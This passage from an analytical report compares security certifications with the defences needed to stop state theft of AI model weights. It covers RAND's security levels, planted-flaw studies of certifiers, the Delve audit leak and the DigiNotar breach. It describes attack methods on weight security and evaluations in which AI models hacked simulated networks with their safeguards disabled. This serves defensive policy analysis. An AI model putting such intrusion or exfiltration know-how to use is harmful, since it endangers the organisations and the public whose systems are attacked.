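| 6.1.2 c–d | Identified risks, with owners, consequences and realistic likelihoods | Lists theft by a state, names the director and records the two estimates |
| 6.1.2 e | Comparison of the risk with the criteria | Finds that the criteria permit acceptance |
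| 6.1.3 a–c | An appropriate treatment, the controls it needs, and a comparison with Annex A | Retains the risk, which needs no further controls, and checks the controls for its other risks against Annex A |
| 6.1.3 d–f | A Statement of Applicability, a treatment plan, and the owner's approval and acceptance of residual risk | Completes the documents and obtains the director's signature |
| 8.1 | Processes that carry out the actions decided under clause 6, with evidence that they ran as planned | Runs its other controls and keeps the records |
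| 8.2–8.3 | Risk assessment and risk treatment in operation | Reassesses the risk at set intervals and carries out its plan |

The auditors could still object in some circumstances. HKAS tells certifiers to check that a client's analysis of threats and their likelihood is "relevant and sound", and that the level of risk it accepts fits its business objectives. If the company had ignored evidence that a state had already attacked it, its estimate of 1% would be hard to defend as realistic. It also could not easily accept the risk if the law or a contract it had agreed to meet through the system required protection against such an attack. The company would still need to keep the controls required for its other risks, so it would probably have reasonable defences against ordinary criminals.

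The weak point is the estimate of likelihood. If the company had put the chance of theft at 20% a year, the expected loss would be €8 million. Halving that loss would save €4 million, more than the defences cost, so under its own criteria the company would have to treat the risk. Such attacks seldom become public, as several of RAND's experts said, so neither the company nor its auditors have good data for choosing between 1% and 20%. The auditors can check that the company gave reasons for its figure and applied its method consistently.

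The calculation may also leave out other people's losses. A theft that does little harm to the company could do great damage to a customer or the public. The definitions in ISO/IEC 27006-1 describe information security risk in terms of harm to "an organization". The company must determine the relevant requirements of its customers and other interested parties, but it decides which of those requirements its management system will address.

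The company's customers would probably not learn that it had accepted the risk. The certificate does not list accepted risks, and neither does the Statement of Applicability, which covers controls. A customer worried about a foreign intelligence service would have to ask for the risk assessment or the risk treatment plan, and the company could refuse.

### The case for a flexible standard

Defenders of ISO/IEC 27001 reply that this flexibility is deliberate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Let's Go Back to the Basics* says that the standard is commonly mistaken for a rigid checklist, and explains that organisations can select controls to suit their needs. A dental practice and an arms manufacturer face different attackers, and a fixed list strict enough for the manufacturer would bankrupt the practice. Accepting some risks openly, with a named person responsible, is also better than ignoring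 them.

The same system could support strong defences. A company worried about state attackers could set criteria that forbid accepting the risk that its most valuable files will be stolen. It could add controls well beyond Annex A, such as keeping those files on an isolated network, and commission long attack simulations to test them. The certifier would then check these measures against the company's plan, return every year, and could record any failure to follow the plan as a nonconformity. The standard also makes top management responsible for providing the necessary resources, which could help a security team get money for expensive protections.

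This is a good defence of the standard as a tool for managing security. It doesn't help an outsider much, because the careful company and the one that accepted the risk would receive the same kind of certificate. The two companies differ in their risk assessments, treatment plans and controls, so a buyer needs to see those and have someone who can judge them.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

In announcing its certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, Anthropic (2025) described a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. The main elements were policies for ethical, secure and accountable development; testing and monitoring of how the systems behave; information for users; and defined responsibilities for oversight.

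These subjects go beyond ISO/IEC 27001, since an AI system can harm people without any breach of security. But a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure how well a company would resist an intrusion. A developer could have thorough procedures for testing whether a model gives dangerous answers and still store the model's weights on a poorly protected server.

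## What stopping a state attacker requires, compared with what the certificates ask

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 specifies how capable an attacker a company's controls must stop. Judging how far a pass falls short of stopping a state therefore requires a list of defences chosen with a state attacker in mind. RAND's study of model weights contains such a list for each of its five security levels. The lists suit very large files that few people need to copy, but most of the measures would help protect any valuable data.

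### How RAND built its benchmarks

RAND's researchers started from the attacks, collecting possible methods from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts: six national security officials, six security specialists from industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. They kept a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The final list has 38 methods in nine categories, ranging from running malicious code and stealing passwords to tampering with suppliers' products, breaking into buildings and recruiting employees.

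The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each step up the scale raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. Because each score covers only one operation, the risk from repeated attempts is higher. If five independent operations each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

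Finally, the researchers assigned defences to levels. If a method scores above 1 for OC3 attackers but not for OC2, the defence against it belongs in SL3. They adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly to add backups in case one defence fails.

### Attacks that mainly states can mount

Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals has little reason to defend against these eight. The last three rows of this table show methods from this group, and the first two show methods that criminals also use.

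| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained agent among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining leverage over the whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting backdoors in the products or algorithms that control access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

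A government can train agents years before it picks a target, because many employers look for similar qualifications. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, who passed weapons research to the Soviet Union. A well-prepared agent may have nothing in their past for a background check to find.

A state can start to gain leverage over an organisation through an investment or a grant. The funder might later promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the organisation's systems. An auditor reviewing the access rights would find that management had approved them all, so the control would pass.

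States also use ordinary methods. Social engineering scores 5 for every class from OC3 upwards, so a company would be making a mistake if it neglected staff training and login security to look for planted agents.

### The requirements side by side

The next table covers eight defensive needs. Its second column combines the SOC 2 criteria with ISO/IEC 27001, including the optional reference controls in Annex A. The other columns give examples from RAND's benchmarks, where each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

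| Need | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | SL2 and SL3 | SL4 or SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Control who can log in; the company chooses the method | SL2: physical security keys for sensitive actions. SL3: two people approve changes to sensitive code | SL4: at least 24 hours for others to block a change to the code that handles the weights. SL5: nobody works on the system alone |
| Patching | Find and treat known flaws; no fixed deadline | SL2: 7 days for staff devices, 21 for production systems. SL3: 2 and 7 days for critical updates | SL4: security staff who can discover zero-days. SL5: a dedicated team that searches for them |
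| Insiders | Hire suitable staff; Annex A lists background checks | SL2: outside the threat model. SL3: screening every six months for people with access; only 20 may copy the weights | SL4: a reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff. SL5: protection for key people against threats and extortion |
| Supply chain | Assess and manage the risks from suppliers | SL2: the security team reviews new suppliers. SL3: suppliers with access must match the company's own security | SL4: only approved applications run on devices with access. SL5: software and hardware come from inside the company or from exceptionally trusted sources |
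| Physical access | Admit only authorised people; a SOC 2 report may carve out the data centre | SL2: a guarded data centre, such as a standard cloud provider's. SL3: two locked or staffed entry points, with regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | SL4: no phones or laptops near the servers. SL5: armed guards and frequent hardware inspections |
| Limits on data leaving | Restrict transfers to authorised users; Annex A lists leakage prevention | SL2: weights stay on servers and staff track copies. SL3: even authorised users cannot simply copy the weights | SL4: hardware limits the output of every connection. SL5: an isolated network or special tamper-resistant devices |
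| Hardware | Protect equipment and dispose of it safely | SL2: the company can see every device on its network. SL3: separate machines for the weights | SL4: audits of the code inside hardware, and chips that protect data during use. SL5: mathematical proof that key components work correctly |
| Adversarial testing | Evaluate controls; a penetration test is optional | SL2: a penetration test by an accredited outsider. SL3: an elite, well-funded team with the system's design, code and employee logins | SL4: testers with experience against foreign intelligence services, who also try to smuggle weights out. SL5: a continuing search for new flaws in the company's own defences |

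The gap is small at SL1, the lowest level. SL1 consists of measures such as two-step login, role-based access, antivirus software and security training for new staff, and a company with a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate may well have all of them. Some go further, such as Discourse, which has the outside penetration test and bug bounty that RAND lists for SL2. But another company could pass the same examination without either, so passing alone does not establish SL2.

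From SL3 upwards, RAND's requirements differ more in kind from those of the certificates. RAND designed its SL3 benchmark to protect the weights from an attacker who already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a zero-day. The cost also rises steeply. At SL4, RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people, more than METR's entire staff, including at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level hacking.

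RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two would be 9%, and through four 0.8%. This only works if the layers are independent. A stolen administrator account that opened several at once would undo most of the benefit. RAND's testers would examine each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system's security. A SOC 2 auditor can be more lenient, as the clean opinion on Discourse showed.

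RAND's detailed benchmarks do not mention SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, but they do refer to other standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It also includes the measures in Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Defense Department's scheme for its contractors, which the department was still defining when RAND wrote. SL4 adds a long list of measures, including controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal cloud programme. In each case RAND requires the measures but not the certificate.

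RAND's omission of the two commercial schemes is weak evidence by itself, because RAND was listing defences and did not need to review every scheme for checking them. The differences in the table are stronger evidence.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, the study's lead author, adds that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state's top-priority operations. The task force behind the draft standard of March 2026 wants developers to have the option of doing both by 2028 or 2029.

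Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker, and their draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The developer would train its most sensitive models, and run them internally, on an air-gapped network, with no connection to outside networks. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility. The enclaves would run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed, and engineers could not develop code inside them. Enclaves would have no direct network link with one another, so moving a whole model between them would mean carrying an encrypted storage device between buildings.

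Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. Because model weights are so large, this limit can protect them even when every alarm has failed. RAND's example for SL3 is a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying one terabyte would take about 285 years. A compressed or partial copy might still be useful, so RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller. A tenfold reduction would still leave more than 28 years. The SL5 draft has not yet set its own limits, and it says that a developer needs other controls if the model is not much larger than the output it has to send. Most companies' secrets are far smaller than model weights. At RAND's example rate, a 10-megabyte design file could be copied in 25 hours.

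The requirements for people and buildings resemble those for US intelligence facilities:

- Sensitive rooms have shielding against stray radio signals and entrances with interlocking doors. They have no windows unless safety codes require them.
- At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.
- Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Those at the highest level go through interviews and fresh screening every 13 months.

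The authors doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also want AI chips that keep weights secret from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor for this, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. Developers have to ask chip makers for such features years ahead, because nobody can add them to a finished chip.

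### Checklists and who fills in the blanks

Checklists may still be useful against states despite these differences. The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It keeps the catalogue's wording and adds stricter instructions. Many of the controls contain blanks. One, for example, requires an organisation to use a diverse set of technologies for whichever components it names. Thiergart and colleagues fill in this blank with two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites. A spy who had planted a backdoor in one manufacturer's device would still have to get past the other.

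The same control could support weak or strong protection, depending on who sets its details and which attacker they have in mind. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 leave most of these decisions to the company. RAND considers this flexibility reasonable when a company is responsible mainly for its own economic well-being. It causes trouble when a theft would harm society more widely, because organisations can have very different ideas of what is secure enough. But RAND also notes that rigid lists of requirements can distract an organisation from its particular needs.

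SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 have one advantage over the SL5 draft, which is that they bring in an outside auditor. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit its secure facilities, and the draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. But commercial auditors mostly compare records and settings with the company's own rules, while the stronger tests in RAND's benchmarks have skilled people try to steal the weights. Nevo proposes going further, with quarterly exercises in which American intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. He argues that commercial penetration tests cannot replicate a state's methods.

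Specialists still see this kind of checking as something to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells auditing and red-teaming services and helped design the survey, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, and the authors disclosed the conflict in detail.

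### How much weight RAND's levels can bear

A defender of commercial certificates could object that this comparison uses an untested benchmark. RAND's levels are based on expert judgement. Its researchers collected many cases in which the attacks had worked, but they did not show that a company at SL4 would have stopped them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the published scores are roughly the middle of their opinions. RAND describes the benchmarks as a starting point that will need correction.

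The experts also disagreed most about the higher security levels, which matter most for state attackers. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Beyond that, some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether only a few dozen people should have access to the weights and whether limits on output work at all.

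This is a serious objection to treating SL4 as a guarantee, or to assuming that every measure on the list is worth its cost. It is a weaker defense of the certificates. Even if the optimists are right and SL3 would stop everyone, a company can pass SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 without the SL3 measures, so a buyer could not infer from a certificate that those measures are in place. If the pessimists are right, a buyer can conclude even less from a certificate about resistance to a top-priority state operation. RAND's estimates may also be too low, because they rely partly on attacks that have become public.

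### AI and the price of a skilled attack

RAND sorted attackers partly by the staff and money they need, and AI is changing both. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its builders had considered likely threats, put the design through a security review and planted no way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

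The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into, and the public version of the model should refuse much of the work. Still, this network had passed a design review, so the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on such reviews.

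Progress had been fast. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete another of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, a 32-step takeover of a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study carried out with OpenAI, also reports improvement, though the model left most of the tests unsolved. It solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

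Safeguards may not keep such abilities from criminals for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In 2025, the AI Security Institute measured these models as 6 to 10 months behind the best. It found a smaller gap in tests that covered progress up to February 2026, but cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the more recent jumps.

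If they do, RAND will need to revise the budgets in its attacker classes. An OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget could pay for about 200 runs at the cost of the fastest one on Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Companies may soon need some SL3 or SL4 defences against software attacks by ordinary criminals. AI helps criminals much less with planting an insider or entering a guarded building, so states will probably keep more of their advantage there.

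## How reliably certifiers find faults: planted flaws and leaked reports

Even a modest standard is useful if auditors notice when a company breaks it. Outsiders have little way of checking whether they do, because a report of no faults may mean that there were none or that the auditor missed them. To test this, two research teams built online shops with known flaws and sought certification for them. Both studied automated website scans, which are much cheaper and shallower than a SOC 2 examination. The closest thing to such a test for SOC 2 was a leak in December 2025 of hundreds of draft reports from Delve, a company that sells compliance software.

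### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Merchants who handle card data must show their banks that they meet PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. A merchant with fewer than a million transactions a year usually does this by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly remote scan of its website. The PCI Security Standards Council, which runs the scheme, approves scanning companies after trying out their scanners on a test site.

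Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a working online shop called BuggyCart and planted 35 flaws in it. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of them, but not the other six, which concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers. The council's rules require a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 before it passes. The researchers ordered scans from six services, four of which the council had approved. They fixed only what each service demanded and had the shop rescanned, to find the smallest set of repairs that would earn a pass.

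All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Some of them forbid customers to publish test results, so the paper gives them numbers instead of names:

| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Of these, found but not treated as a bar to passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
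| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share one system | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Some flaws remained because the scanners could not find them. No service detected that the shop accepted passwords over an unencrypted connection. None found either of the two SQL injection flaws, which let a visitor type database commands into a login form and can expose a whole customer database. The scanners missed these flaws despite sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on the flaws that the PCI services had missed, and only one of them found one of the two SQL injection flaws.

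Other flaws remained because the services found them but passed the shop anyway. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet. The council's guide recommends failing a site for that, but only Scanners 2 and 5 did so. Scanner 1, the most expensive, also passed the shop even though its encryption certificate was for the wrong domain name. According to the paper's detailed results, five of the six services broke the council's scanning rules by passing the shop despite such flaws.

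The team then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a gentler tool that looked for 17 of the flaws. It found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented a pass, and 43% had two or more. Rahaman and his co-authors assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks require one, but did not confirm this. The flaws also varied widely in severity. The most common, found on 63% of the sites, was failing to check whether scripts loaded from elsewhere had been altered. More direct dangers were rarer, with 14% of sites sending sensitive information unencrypted, 9% running outdated remote-access software and 5% leaving a database port open. None of the sites used the default database password.

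### Website security seals

A security seal is a badge showing shoppers that a security company has scanned a website. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied ten companies that sell such seals for $84 to $2,388 a year. The researchers built an online shop with twelve flaws and had eight of the companies scan it. The other two required proof of a real business.

The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws that it claimed to cover. Two providers found nothing, because they had only listed the server's open connections and looked for certain files. Four of the eight providers missed a textbook SQL injection flaw. Of the four that offered to look for malware, only two found the well-known specimen that the team had planted. A shop that bought all eight seals would still have had four undetected flaws.

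Automated scanning was partly to blame, since three popular commercial scanners found only 45% to 55% of the flaws, and a person could do much better. The researchers asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. They spent at most eight hours on each and found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four shops among them, they could order goods at a price they chose. Another site with a seal exposed a flaw before any test began, when the apostrophe in the word "don't" in the researchers' request caused a database error. Nine volunteers are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the results show that an attacker needed little effort to find severe flaws in some certified sites.

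The team also matched 2,238 websites with seals to 2,238 without, by type and popularity, and compared nine visible signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed by more than chance would explain. Sites with seals more often protected their login cookies from theft by scripts (42% versus 30%), but less often had protection against forged requests (6% versus 12%) and against being embedded in a hostile page (4% versus 5%).

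A seal can even help an attacker choose a target. If a scan finds a flaw and the owner does not fix it within a few days, most providers replace the badge with an invisible image. Shoppers don't notice, but a program that visits the site every day can detect the change. Over two months, the researchers watched 8,302 sites and saw seals vanish or reappear on 333 of them. A seal can also vanish because a contract has expired, but for three providers, details on the linked status page let the researchers identify 104 sites that were probably vulnerable. An attacker could then buy a seal from the same provider, record the requests its scanner makes, and send them to the vulnerable site to locate the flaw. A provider could avoid this by leaving the badge in place, but the seal would then no longer show that a site had passed its scans.

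### What has changed, and what carries over to audits

Both studies describe old products. McAfee changed its seal during the 2014 research so that a site could earn it by passing a malware scan alone. Version 4 of PCI DSS, whose last new requirements took effect in March 2025, added rules on the scripts that run on payment pages, the most common weakness in the survey of live sites. The PCI council told Rahaman's team that it had passed the paper to the companies that run its test sites, that it keeps changing the tests so that scanning vendors cannot learn them, and that it warns or removes vendors after complaints. Scanners built on recent AI models could probably find many flaws that the tested ones missed. The detection rates are therefore a poor guide to scanning in 2026, though better software would not stop a service from finding a fault and passing the site anyway.

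The rates apply even less to SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. An auditor who inspects a company's settings would have a fair chance of finding a database open to the internet or card numbers stored unencrypted. But neither kind of audit requires anyone to type database commands into a login form, so a flaw like BuggyCart's could go unnoticed in a careful audit if the company's own testers had missed it.

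Nobody can easily run the same experiment on these audits. Rahaman's team left out the on-site assessments that large merchants undergo because studying them would have required cooperation from the companies that perform them. A planted-flaw test of SOC 2 would need a company with real staff and months of records, and an auditor unaware of the test.

### The leaked Delve reports

Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023 to help companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other frameworks. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. In late December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email saying that their draft audit reports were fraudulent and had been publicly accessible through an online spreadsheet. A few days later, Delve's chief executive confirmed to customers that human error had exposed a document with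 links to draft reports, but he called the claims about the audits false.

In March 2026 an employee of a former client published an analysis of the files under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, worked with people from other client companies and counted 575 leaked documents, of which 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 reports. The group searched the SOC 2 files for particular passages:

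| Passage | Where it should come from | SOC 2 reports that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about software that scans employees' devices | The client's description of its system | 493 of 494 |
| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | The client's description of its system | 492 of 494 |
| A finding that incident response could not be tested because there had been no incidents, with the same word missing each time | The auditor's test results | 259 of 259 Type 2 reports |
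| A finding that no significant changes had occurred among key staff | The auditor's test results | 259 of 259 Type 2 reports |

Some coverage overstated the first of these counts. Corporate Compliance Insights, for example, reported that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, but the count shows only that they shared a sentence. Shared sentences in system descriptions are weak evidence of wrongdoing because many companies start from a template. Delve also attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

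A template explains the uniform test results less well, because those should depend on what happened at each company. Suppose 99% of companies have no significant change in key staff during a three-month audit period. The chance that all 259 would have none is 0.99^259, or about 7%. If the share is 90%, the chance is less than one in 500 billion. The same reports also all stated that no client had lost a customer. Some drafts contained the auditor's favourable opinion before the client had described its system. Drafts that someone had generated from random letters such as "sdf" also contained a favourable opinion.

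These files are strong evidence that auditors' conclusions were in the drafts before an auditor could have reached them, but weaker evidence about what the auditors did afterwards. DeepDelver says that Delve told one client the drafts were only a starting point. But DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports and found no difference in the text except the auditor's signature. That comparison covered a handful of the 494, and the text would also match if an auditor had checked the evidence and agreed with the draft. The auditors' working papers would show whether this happened, and a court or professional body could demand them.

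DeepDelver's other allegations depend more on personal accounts and screenshots. They include ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, invented evidence of staff training, and audit firms that signed whatever they received. DeepDelver also admits that the client company adopted policies it knew were untrue. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026), on an advisory firm's blog, describes a second batch of internal material said to come from a Delve employee. Delve disputes the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports its reply that customers can choose their own auditors and that other companies widely use the firms in its network.

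The consequences for Delve's business are better established. Its chief operating officer confirmed that Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Several well-known clients announced that they were moving to rivals. In a statement on 4 April 2026, carried by Infinity Compliance (2026), Delve said that investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. It also offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. None of this establishes that Delve or its auditors committed fraud, because clients and investors have reasons to leave a company under suspicion whether or not the suspicion is correct.

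The AICPA also responded publicly. As Pearlman paraphrases its notice in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, the AICPA promised to act against any members involved who had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or did not take part in its peer-review programme.

### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and it usually wants a favourable report quickly. The buyers who rely on that report have no say in the choice. If an audit firm asks for more evidence and records more exceptions than its competitors, a client can switch firms the next year.

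Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of WhiteHat Security, a scanning vendor approved by the PCI council, described this pressure openly in *Security Experts*, an article in the trade publication eWeek (Vaas 2007). "The entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities," he complained. Some customers wanted to argue about the severity of a finding because they needed to pass, and Grossman said his company had sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them. He was criticising his competitors, but also admitting that his own strictness had cost him business.

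The pressure can also affect how a scanner works. Van Goethem and his co-authors note that a paying client will not tolerate a false alarm that removes its seal. A provider may therefore set its scanner to report only the clearest cases and so miss more real flaws. In much of their advertising, providers promised higher sales, with testimonials claiming increases of 5% to 20%, and said less about the flaws their scans had found.

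Price competition adds to the problem. DeepDelver's employer negotiated Delve's quote down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. DeepDelver later approached one of the certifiers directly and was offered both audits for less than $2,000. If these figures are right, they leave little money for examining evidence.

A strict auditor could still charge more if buyers rewarded strictness, but buyers can do that only if they read the report. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never looked at it and only recorded that it existed. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company had no real documents to show them and lost several sales. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that ordinary follow-up questions can expose a worthless report and give companies a commercial reason to want a real audit.

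### Checks on auditors

Peer review is the main check on SOC 2 auditors in the United States. Firms in the AICPA's programme undergo a review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols, as Pearlman explains, so it can truthfully advertise that it belongs to the programme before anyone has reviewed its work. The delay is reasonable because reviewers need finished audits to examine, but the same people could close one firm and open another, which would restart the 18 months.

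The reviews may become more thorough. The AICPA's new instruction to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 reports could catch the kind of repetition that DeepDelver described, which would make a poor grade more likely. In some cases a specialist also checks the reviewer's conclusions. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, reports that this second check has improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but gives no figures. It is too early to know whether the 2026 measures work.

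Rahaman's study provides a direct test of the PCI council's own evaluation of certifying services. Four of the six services in the study had passed that evaluation, and all four certified a faulty shop. The sample was too small to show whether approved services do better than unapproved ones, although the best of the six was approved and the worst was not.

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS can suspend ISO certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to audit carefully. But like everyone else, these bodies seldom know in advance what an auditor should have found, so they cannot tell how many faults certifiers miss. One way to find out would be to plant faults in a few consenting companies.

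Holding a careless auditor liable is slow. A customer who suffers a loss may be able to sue, but would generally have to show that it relied on the report and that the auditor's mistake contributed to the loss. A buyer who filed the report unread would struggle to show reliance. Companies that deceive their certifiers may also face little immediate risk. Rahaman's team found no direct legal penalty in the United States for an untruthful PCI questionnaire, although a card company may fine a merchant after a breach. Most of the answers are also hard to check from outside. In the longest questionnaire for merchants, 271 of the 340 questions concern company policies and similar matters that an external scan cannot verify.

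Customers can do some checking themselves. IANS advises Delve's clients to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests, and to treat a control as unproven if the report's conclusion does not match how the company works. Other buyers could apply the same checks to any supplier. A buyer who has two reports from the same audit firm could also compare their test results.

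### What better auditors could fix

Scanner 2 was not lenient and required the researchers to repair everything it had found, including one fault that turned out to be a false alarm. The shop it passed still had seven flaws, all of which the council's rules required a merchant to fix. Scanner 1 missed eleven flaws and let pass seven more that it had found. Stricter enforcement would have dealt with those seven, but the other eleven called for a different method, such as having a person spend a day trying to break in.

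SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits can fail in the same two ways. An auditor who copies conclusions from a template, accepts invented meeting minutes or overlooks a missing control has done the job badly, and a better auditor would catch much of this. If DeepDelver's account is accurate, a competent auditor would have rejected the invented records and asked what had happened to the penetration test. The company would then have had to hold its meetings, train its staff and pay someone to attack its systems, which would have made it a harder target for ordinary criminals.

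Even that auditor would have judged the company only on the controls and scope its managers had chosen. Those did not have to cover an unknown flaw in a supplier's software or a foreign intelligence service approaching an engineer.

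## State breaches where the audit had missed or misreported a weakness

When a certified company is breached, investigators' findings about its defences can be compared with what its auditors had reported. Three well-documented cases allow this comparison: DigiNotar, a Dutch company attacked in 2011; the hotel group Starwood and its later owner Marriott, where an intruder had access to the network from 2014 to 2018; and the American credit agency Equifax, which lost the records of more than 145 million people in 2017. These cases can show how audits go wrong, but not how often they do. The evidence that a state was responsible ranges from suspicion to a formal indictment.

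### DigiNotar

DigiNotar sold digital certificates, the files that let a web browser check that it has reached a real website, not an impostor. Browsers around the world trusted the company, so anyone who could make it issue a false certificate for google.com could pose as Google. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services, and "qualified" certificates that give an electronic signature the legal force of a handwritten one.

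On 1 November 2010, the certification arm of the accounting firm PwC, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010), certified DigiNotar for three years, confirming that its management system for issuing certificates met two European standards, ETSI TS 101 456 and ETSI TS 102 042. According to Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the Dutch government's audit service, auditors examined such companies fully every three years and partly every year, and always announced their visits. Their last report on DigiNotar dates from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

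The security firm Fox-IT investigated the attack. Its final report, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, gives this sequence:

- 17 June 2011: The intruder took over public web servers. An earlier investigation had found that one of them ran software with a known flaw.
- 17–29 June: The intruder moved on to computers in the office network.
- 1 July: By relaying connections through those machines, the intruder reached the protected part of the network, which held the servers that issued certificates.
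- 10 July: The intruder issued the first false certificate. Fox-IT eventually identified 531.
- 19 July: A routine check exposed some of them. DigiNotar revoked those it found and kept the break-in secret.
- 4–29 August: Someone used an overlooked certificate for google.com to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

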